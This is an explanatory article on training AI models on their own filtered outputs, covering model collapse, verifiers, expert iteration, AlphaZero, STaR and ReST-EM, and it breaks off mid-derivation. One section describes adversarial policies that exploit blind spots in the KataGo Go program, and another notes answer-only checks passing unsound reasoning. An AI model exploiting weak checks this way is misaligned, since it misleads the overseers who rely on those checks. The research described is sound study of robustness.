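# Expert iteration and self-taught reasoning: training AI on its own filtered outputs, and whether a ban on self-improvement should cover it

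## How a model can be trained on its own outputs

A self-training loop repeatedly trains an AI model on its own outputs, after some check has selected or scored them. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, learned from games it played against itself. STaR, a method from 2022, trains a language model on the solutions it wrote that end in the right answer. In expert iteration, another kind of self-training loop, a search finds better moves or answers than the model's first attempt, and the model then learns to imitate them. It is not obvious why this should work, since all the training material came from the model itself.

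### Weights, sampling and the policy

A language model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the adjustable numbers inside it. Small research models have around a hundred million weights, and larger ones have billions. Training means changing the weights. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a program goes through an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

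The finished model does not look up answers. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. This is sampling, and it explains why the same prompt can yield different responses on different runs. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

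$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Researchers call $\pi$ the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, where it also covers the probabilities that a game-playing program gives to its possible moves. The weights determine the policy, so everything a self-training loop achieves comes from changing the weights to shift probability from some responses to others.

### One problem through the loop

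A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 27. Suppose a model gets school problems like this right about a quarter of the time (an invented figure). Self-training loops differ greatly in their details, but they share four steps.

1. Propose. The program samples eight written solutions from the model. Two of them reach 27. Three slip in the subtraction and end at 37, two add the 45 and end at 117, and one works out 6 × 12 as 62 and ends at 17.
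2. Check or search. A verifier, meaning whatever decides which outputs are good, examines the solutions. Here it is an answer key containing the number 27. Elsewhere it may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a suite of tests for computer code or another model. Some loops also spend extra computation at this point on looking for a better output than the first attempts, which is what "search" means here.
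3. Select. The program keeps the two solutions that reached 27 and throws the other six away.
4. Update. Fine-tuning on the two survivors makes each of their tokens a little more probable. The new weights replace the old, and the next round starts from them.

A model trained on a single problem might memorise the answer, "27". Real loops use thousands of problems, and the model solves them all with the same weights, so a change that makes "subtract what the baker sold" more probable in one solution can carry over to problems about buses or apples.

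### What the selection contributes

Had the program skipped the selection and trained on all eight solutions, the loop would have gone nowhere, and a line of algebra shows why. Training on a response $y$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes $y$ more probable. For responses sampled from the current policy, these directions cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

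The probabilities must sum to one, so each response can gain only at the expense of the others, and 37 stays the most probable answer. Now let $r(y)$ be 1 when a fixed verifier accepts a response and 0 when it doesn't, and train only on the accepted ones. The average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla \Pr(\text{the verifier accepts}),$$

which points toward a higher chance of passing the check. The samples are the same in both cases. All that has changed is one yes or no per sample, and the model did not supply it.

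The cancellation in the first formula holds only on average. Any real batch of samples leaves some random error, and the errors add up over many rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that rare things vanish first, and that in the simplest mathematical version of the process only one outcome is left at the end. They called this model collapse. If something has a probability below one in a thousand and each generation learns from a thousand samples, it will appear less than once per generation on average. Once it has dropped out, later generations have nothing to learn it from. The researchers also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church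 towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Nobody in that experiment checked the text between generations, and even without such checks, mixing a random tenth of the original data back in each time reduced the damage to a minor loss. The result therefore doesn't show that a model cannot benefit from machine-made text at all, though it is sometimes taken to. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) surveys remedies and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical to keeping the models stable. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes filtering low-quality samples as the current consensus.

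*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the filter contributes on a task where a computer can check every answer exactly. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues (a standard quantity in linear algebra) of five-by-five matrices. When the model gave one answer per problem, always taking the most probable next token, 20.2% of its answers came within 1% of the truth. The researchers then had it produce fifty candidates per problem. Accuracy rose to 60.4% when they used an outside check to pick the best candidate. When they used the model's own probabilities to pick, accuracy was 19.2%, slightly worse than with a single attempt. The candidates therefore included a good answer for about three problems in five, but the model's own ranking did not help find it.

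The researchers then trained new transformers from scratch on the first model's answers to new matrices, with one answer per matrix. A model trained on ten million unchecked answers, fifty times the size of the original training set, performed worse than the model that had produced them. When the researchers first used a perfect check to remove the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

Perfect checks are rare outside arithmetic and games, so it matters how bad a check can be before it stops helping. Feng and colleagues have a neat result for this, in the idealised case of a two-way classification with unlimited data. Say that a fraction $p$ of the model's answers is wrong, and that the verifier keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones among the survivors exactly when $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, that is, when

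$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

The newly trained model ends up always right on one side of this threshold and always wrong on the other. The threshold is 0.5 with no filter and 1 with a perfect filter. The change is less abrupt in real training, but in the eigenvalue task the new models overtook the old one at a threshold of about 0.65. That corresponds to a fairly poor verifier, one that keeps every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones.

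### Where the information comes from

If the verifier's yes-or-no verdicts supply the information that a model's raw outputs lack, then training on the filtered outputs should teach the model what the verifier has learned and little more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network that had learned from 60,000 real pictures to tell real digits from generated ones. In each round, the generator trained on the tenth of its own output that the verifier rated highest for each digit. After forty rounds it scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 pictures scored 17.56. Without the verifier, the digits degenerated. The verifier's acceptances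 and rejections had given the generator most of what the larger collection contains, although it saw only 500 of those pictures.

They also proved that, for linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship to data), such a loop converges on the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. If the verifier is slightly biased, results improve early, then stall and may get worse. Linear regression is very different from a language model, but the same early gains and plateau appeared when they fine-tuned a small language model to summarise news. When they ran that experiment without filtering, the model's score fluctuated around its starting value for fifteen rounds and did not collapse, much as the cancelling average would suggest.

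This account fits an answer key or a second network well enough, but it fits AlphaZero badly. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet training from them produced a large network with a lot of chess skill. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take this as one of their puzzles in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. By the classical measures of information, a fixed computation cannot meaningfully add to what its inputs contain, so AlphaZero should have learned next to nothing. They answer that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom the best move in every position is already implicit in the rules. But when the consequences of the rules are worked out, a learner with limited computing power can pick up structure that was out of its reach before. They define a quantity, epiplexity, for the amount of such structure, and note that it does not measure whether the structure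 is useful for any given task.

So information can enter a loop from outside, through a verifier that holds facts the model lacks, or it can come from computation, when the loop works out something the model could not produce in one go and training stores the result in the weights. Computation also gives some reason to hope that a model can usefully check its own work. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) notes that finding the most probable response to a prompt is, in the worst case, computationally intractable, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore be better at judging responses than at writing them. The eigenvalue experiment is a reason not to rely on this, and so is a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, which reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same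 blind spots as the model that wrote the response. Using a stronger judge does not always help either. When Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 select among news summaries written by the older and weaker Llama-2, the result was about as good as selecting at random.

A filter that favours certain kinds of output also shifts the model toward those kinds, because it removes the others from the training data. The verifier in the digit experiment rejected hard-to-draw variants disproportionately often, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* shows that a filter that has access to only part of the data can cause the loss of diversity it is meant to prevent.

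### Why researchers call this self-improvement

Researchers mostly use the "self" in "self-improvement" loosely, even though much can depend on an outside verifier. In the technical overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define self-improvement as a way of learning in which a model repeatedly enhances its own capabilities "without continuous human-in-the-loop supervision". They require autonomy and continuity. Autonomy means that no person labels data or corrects outputs once the loop is running. Continuity means that each round builds on the results of earlier rounds, so a single pass of filtering and training does not count. They state explicitly that "self" does not rule out external components, and list teacher models, verifiers, critics and reward models (models trained to score outputs) among those a loop may use.

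By this definition, the loop in the baker's rolls example counts as self-improvement, provided that a program compares the solutions with the key and the loop runs for more than one round, even though people wrote the problems, the key and the training program. If a teacher marked the solutions by hand in every round, the loop would not qualify, although the model might improve just as much. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* instead reserves the term for cases where the model acts as its own verifier, which excludes loops with an answer key.

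Developers routinely use loops that meet the looser definition to build language models. Yi and colleagues describe accept-or-reject filtering of a model's outputs as a core component of modern training pipelines. Politicians and campaigners want to ban or limit self-improving AI. Stan (2026), in *Civilizational extinction risk*, relays a report that the US congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill to do this after talks with AI safety nonprofits. Should such a ban cover a model that learns from its own correct answers?

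## Learning from search: expert iteration and AlphaZero

The loop in the baker's rolls example can train only on answers the model happened to sample. Expert iteration adds a search for better answers. The search relies on the model, so each time the model trains on the answers found, the search improves too. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method under this name and tested it on the board game Hex.

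### The apprentice and the expert

The method has two parts, which Anthony and colleagues call the apprentice and the expert. The apprentice is a neural network that assigns a probability to each move in a position without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search that explores many continuations before choosing a move, and it uses the apprentice's probabilities to decide which continuations to focus on. Each round has four steps.

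1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it favours.
3. The apprentice trains to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

In ordinary imitation learning, the expert never changes, so the apprentice has little to gain once it has caught up. In expert iteration, the expert improves whenever the apprentice does. In each round, the apprentice can at most close the gap between itself and the expert, and how much of the gap it closes depends on how well it imitates.

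In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Using a nine-by-nine board, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, which contained no network and ran 10,000 simulated games per move. Without any lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. They then put the network inside the search, and the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search half as fast, but the extra time doesn't account for most of the gain, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original.

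They also compared two ways of training the apprentice. One network learned to predict the expert's chosen move, and the other learned to predict how the expert had divided its simulations among all the moves. The first got the chosen move wrong 47.0% of the time and the second 47.7%, yet the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The division of simulations shows when two moves are nearly equal, so training penalizes the network little for confusing them and focuses it on the decisions that matter.

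After the full loop, the program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion Hex program, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side, and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. MoHex 2.0 was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on a larger board. Anthony and colleagues had no copy of it to play against, so they claim only that their program was competitive with the best.

### How AlphaGo Zero searches

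Researchers at DeepMind independently developed the same method for Go. Anthony and colleagues estimated that DeepMind used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as they had. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from the games of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. Later that year, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero.

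Both programs use a single network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ represents the network's weights. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is the policy, a list with one probability for each move. The second, $v$, estimates the game's outcome for the player to move, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of the tree, and each branch is a move. The program adds to the tree by running hundreds of simulations, each of which has three stages.

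1. Select. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

2. Evaluate. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once, which gives a value $v$ and a probability for each next move. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the result instead.
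3. Back up. The program returns along the path it took, adds one to the visit count of each move on it and updates the averages.

The expression in the first stage is the PUCT formula. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that simulations reached after playing $a$ from $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times simulations have taken the move, the sum under the root adds up the visits to all the moves $b$ available in $s$, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits. A move that the network overrates will get many early visits, but it will keep getting them only if its average value stays high.

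Suppose a position has three legal moves, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 800 simulations, their visit counts are 200, 560 and 40. The table adds invented average values that fit those counts when $c = 1$.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value $Q$ | Bonus | $Q$ + bonus | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 200 | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.30 | 560 | 0.170 | 0.015 | 0.185 | 0.70 |
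| Third | 0.10 | 40 | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.184 | 0.05 |

The sums of $Q$ and bonus are almost equal because the program always visits the move with the highest sum, and each visit lowers that move's bonus. The second move's average value is only 0.07 higher than the first's, but its bonus had to fall a long way before the other moves' sums could match its own. It therefore received 70% of the visits, although the network had given it half the probability it gave the first move.

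### Training on the visit counts

The search converts visit counts into probabilities $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. With $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are the shares in the last column: 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. During self-play, the program draws its next move from these probabilities. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root so that the search can still explore moves to which the network gives low probability.

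At the end of the game, the rules determine the outcome $z$, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in AlphaZero, 0 for a draw. Every position in the game now comes with a set of search probabilities and a final result, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the network's prediction $v$. The second is the cross-entropy between the search probabilities $\pi_a$ and the network's probabilities $p_a$, which is smallest when the two agree. (Here, as in the AlphaZero papers, $\pi$ is the output of the search and $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy, whereas in the previous section $\pi$ was the model's own policy.) The last term is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant $\kappa$, which discourages fitting noise in the data.

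If the network predicted $v = 0.1$ in the example and the player went on to win, the first term is $(1-0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second term is 1.09 with the old probabilities and would fall to 0.75 if the network reproduced the new target exactly. A single training step makes only a small part of this change, but it lowers the first move's probability and raises the second's. As with the school problems, the change can carry over to other positions.

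A game yields only one result, however long it is, just as the answer key gave only a yes or no for each solution to the baker's problem. The search adds a training target for every position in the game. Even when a player wins despite a blunder, the search probabilities can still train the network to avoid it.

### What the training cost and what it achieved

In its first run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations per move. After 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. It played the match on a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while the older version used 48. Writers on AI risk have since disputed whether we can learn anything about runaway growth from a rise like this.

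Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

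A second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm, but with human data and hand-made features, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network win 55% of its games against the best earlier one before generating training games. It kept a single network and updated it continually. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same settings, using 800 simulations per move.

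| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

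The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64, of a newer type, to train the networks. A single chip would need about five years to do what 5,000 did in nine hours. The hardware in the chess match was also unequal, with AlphaZero running on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Stockfish still examined far more positions, about 70 million per second against AlphaZero's 80 thousand. AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to direct the search to a few promising lines.

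When AlphaZero appeared, most strong chess programs relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned over decades. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

### Why search improves on the policy, and when it does not

The loop works only if the search plays better than the network inside it. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone, always choosing the most probable move. Even alone, the network was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using search, which was rated 3,144. Training had stored in the network's weights much of what earlier searches found.

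Part of the reason is that the search runs the network on hundreds of later positions, some of them close to the end of the game, instead of relying only on its evaluation of the current one. Where a simulation reaches the end, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. It then averages the results. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging tends to cancel the network's errors, while the method used in conventional chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides, passes the largest errors up to the root of the search tree.

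Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, gave a more exact account. They showed that the shares of visits approximate the probabilities $y$ that maximise

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

The first term is the average value of playing according to $y$. $\mathrm{KL}(P,y)$ measures how far $y$ has moved from the network's prior $P$ and is zero when they are the same. $N$ is the number of simulations and $|A|$ the number of possible moves. The search therefore favors higher value but penalizes departures from the prior, and the penalty's weight $\lambda_N$ falls as $N$ grows.

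The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one according to the search's estimates. Keeping $y = P$ would incur no penalty, so a different $y$ can be chosen only if its average value is higher. In the three-move example, $\lambda_N$ is 0.035 and the exact solution is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, which matches the visit shares to two decimal places. The average value rises from 0.12 under the old policy to 0.15 under the new one.

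The search's own estimates, the values $Q$, can be wrong. The search can then move probability toward a worse move, and training will teach the network to repeat the mistake until a later game exposes it.

The approximation also breaks down when there are too few simulations for the number of moves. Visit counts from five simulations can't represent a preference of 0.70 to 0.25 to 0.05. The search doesn't improve its estimate of a move it never tries, however good the move is, and if it finds a strong continuation late, it takes more simulations for the visit counts to reflect it. Grill and colleagues tested this on video games with a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. They compared training on visit counts with a variant that calculates the exact solution, using Ms Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. The variant scored much better with 5 simulations per step, and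 the two reached comparable scores from about 24 simulations onward. Most of the benefit at 5 simulations came from giving the network a better target to imitate.

AlphaZero depends on other features of games. It is given the exact rules, which it uses to work out the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. It can also try millions of moves without consequences. A company deciding whether to open a factory has no such simulator, and it may take years to find out whether the decision was right. MuZero can search without being given the rules, because it learns a model of its environment, but it is still trained toward a score.

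### Superhuman programs with blind spots

A program trained by this loop can have serious weaknesses even when the game has exact rules and a clear winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

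Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

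This adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of games with ten million simulations per move, which would take a powerful home computer over an hour. The adversary is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Other people have since beaten several other top Go programs in the same way.

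Self-play gave some reason to expect a more robust player, since in idealised versions it converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Anthony and colleagues had also argued that search protects against learning to beat only the current opponent, because it considers several replies to each move. But KataGo's search and its training games both depend on its network. If the network misjudges ring-shaped groups, the search may repeat the mistake, and an opponent with the same weakness will seldom exploit it. The rules scored every training game correctly, but KataGo got no feedback from games it never played.

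KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had won none of 50 games against a new network, even when the network ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the network running 4,096 simulations per move.

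In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. They also tried two other defences.

- Against the KataGo network of May 2024, a new adversary won 56% of games, although KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary had found a trick without rings that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, though it worked less well against deeper search.
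- The researchers also ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the defender took turns to train. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations.
- Finally, they built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Ring attacks beat that as well.

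The defences did make attacks harder, especially at high numbers of simulations, and no attack came close to the original 97% against a fully defended program with deep search. They also worked well against attacks the program had already seen, but did not teach it the general idea behind them, which amateurs pick up easily. Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents of equal strength that judge positions the same way may have little incentive to explore other positions. They have not shown this directly, and training a network against more varied opponents would be a better test.

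### From games to proofs and language

Mathematics written in a formal language has something close to the rules of a game. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modelled on AlphaZero that learns to find proofs in Lean. A statement to prove takes the place of a position in the game, a proof step takes the place of a move, and Lean checks whether the proof is complete and correct.

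In Go, self-play creates an endless supply of new positions with a suitable opponent. A proof system has no opponent, so it needs another source of problems, and mathematicians have written comparatively few in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical writing. According to a DAIR.AI summary, about one million problems became about 80 million formal statements, and a Nature Asia press release (2025) also gives the 80 million figure. A translation that changes the meaning of the original problem can still be useful, because Lean can check a proof of the resulting statement.

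At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined result was equivalent to a silver medal, the first time an AI system had reached medal level (Google DeepMind, 2024). AlphaProof needed several days of computation (Science Media Centre Spain, *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025), while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

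Lean checks each of AlphaProof's proofs and rejects any that are wrong. But AlphaProof can still share the Go programs' other weakness, because even a perfect checker does not make up for kinds of problems missing from the training set.

Ordinary written reasoning has no such checker for its intermediate steps. A language model also chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each point, far more than the legal moves in a Go position. A search over single tokens would therefore run into the shortage of simulations that Grill and colleagues describe. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, based their method on AlphaZero but treated a whole step of reasoning as a move. Their search turns a verdict on the final answer into preferences between individual steps. They then trained the language model on those preferences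 with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, and repeated the process with the updated model.

They reported large gains on arithmetic and common-sense questions. But they judged the steps by combining a check of the final answer with the model's evaluation of its own work. AlphaZero's value estimates also come from the model, but millions of finished games correct them. A language model's rating of a half-finished argument gets much weaker correction, because an argument can reach the right answer through a bad step. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that tree search did not help it train its reasoning model R1.

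## Learning from correct answers: self-taught reasoning, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning

Most self-training loops for language models sample complete solutions, without tree search, and compare the final answers with a key, as in the baker's rolls example. They do not check the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The training signal is therefore coarser than in AlphaZero, which had a target for every move, but answer keys are easy to obtain. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a model trained largely in this way had matched OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time, on competition mathematics.

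### The STaR algorithm

In 2022, developers usually got a language model to reason in steps in one of two ways. They fine-tuned it on worked solutions, which somebody had to write, or they put a few worked examples in the prompt. Prompting took little work, but it usually gave worse results than fine-tuning the model to state answers with no reasoning. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a way to turn a few worked examples into thousands. They started with the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, about ten worked examples, and a large set of questions with answers but no reasoning. The method runs in rounds of four steps.

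1. Put the worked examples in front of every question and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
2. Keep the reasoning wherever the answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. If its reasoning now ends at the correct answer, keep the reasoning and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and use the resulting model in the next round.

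The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. Without this step, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so it stops improving once it solves no new ones. A hint makes it easier to work backward, so a model with the number 27 in its prompt is less likely to add the 45 rolls the baker sold. Because the training data leaves out the hint, the next model trains on the solution as if the previous model had found it without help.

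Unlike the loop in the baker's rolls example, STaR restarts from the original model in the fourth step. After the fine-tuned model has produced a set of solutions, STaR discards its weights and trains the original model again to avoid overfitting. Each round passes only a better collection of solutions to the next.

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

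| How GPT-J was prepared | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning to answer directly. Direct fine-tuning used the whole training set, whereas STaR with hints trained on 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and only 28.7% of the GSM8K problems, because it never produced an acceptable solution to the rest. Hints supplied 0.5% of the GSM8K training set, which explains why they made little difference there.

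Hints mattered more in a third test, adding long numbers. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. Without them, the model made little progress on sums of one length until it had mastered the next shorter length.

The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### What passes an answer-only check

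Suppose a model faces questions with five options. It reasons soundly 40% of the time, and then always picks the right option. Otherwise it guesses (the figures are invented). The answer key accepts

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.52$$

of its outputs, and $0.12/0.52$, or 23%, of the accepted ones contain unsound reasoning. With only two options, the unsound share would be 43%. With a numerical answer, where lucky guesses are rare, it would be close to zero. Zelikman and colleagues list questions with a high chance of a lucky guess as an open problem for their method.

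Guesses of this kind should become rarer over successive rounds, because they are usually wrong and the filter rejects them. If the next model reproduced the accepted mixture on each question, it would reason soundly 77% of the time, and only about 6% of its accepted outputs would be unsound.

Checking answers against a key does not remove bad reasoning that reliably comes with the right answer. A model may pick the correct option by association and then write an empty justification for it, which will pass the check every time. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA. Asked where a dog would bark at a squirrel that had run home, the model answered, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree (d)." In another case, a model that had seen hints during training wrote that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at the airport, but then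 gave the hinted answer, the train station.

There is some evidence that the reasoning still improved. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after the loop, and asked twenty crowdworkers to rank the explanations for a sample of them. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the earlier one. They also tended to prefer it to explanations written by people, but many of those were very poor. The researchers don't claim that the model explains its answers as well as a person does.

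An alternative to hints is to sample more solutions per question, with more randomness. Zelikman and colleagues tried this and found that it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In the addition task, the model's written working degenerated into nonsense. A year later, a Google DeepMind team chose to sample many solutions and give up hints, because in its early experiments hints greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. The two findings don't contradict each other, since the second team had larger models and harder mathematics problems. Which method leads to more wrong reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task.

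### Rejection sampling and ReST-EM

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning means drawing many outputs from a model, discarding those the verifier rejects and training on the rest. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) repeated this for several rounds in *Beyond Human Data* and called the method ReST-EM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the solutions, because the key contains the answer 27 but not the working that leads to it.

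The goal is to raise the probability that the model's response $y$ to a problem $x$ passes the check. Let $\pi$ be the model's own policy, as in the first section, and let $q$ be any other way of assigning probabilities to responses. Then

$$\log \Pr(\text{accept} \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \Pr(\text{accept} \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

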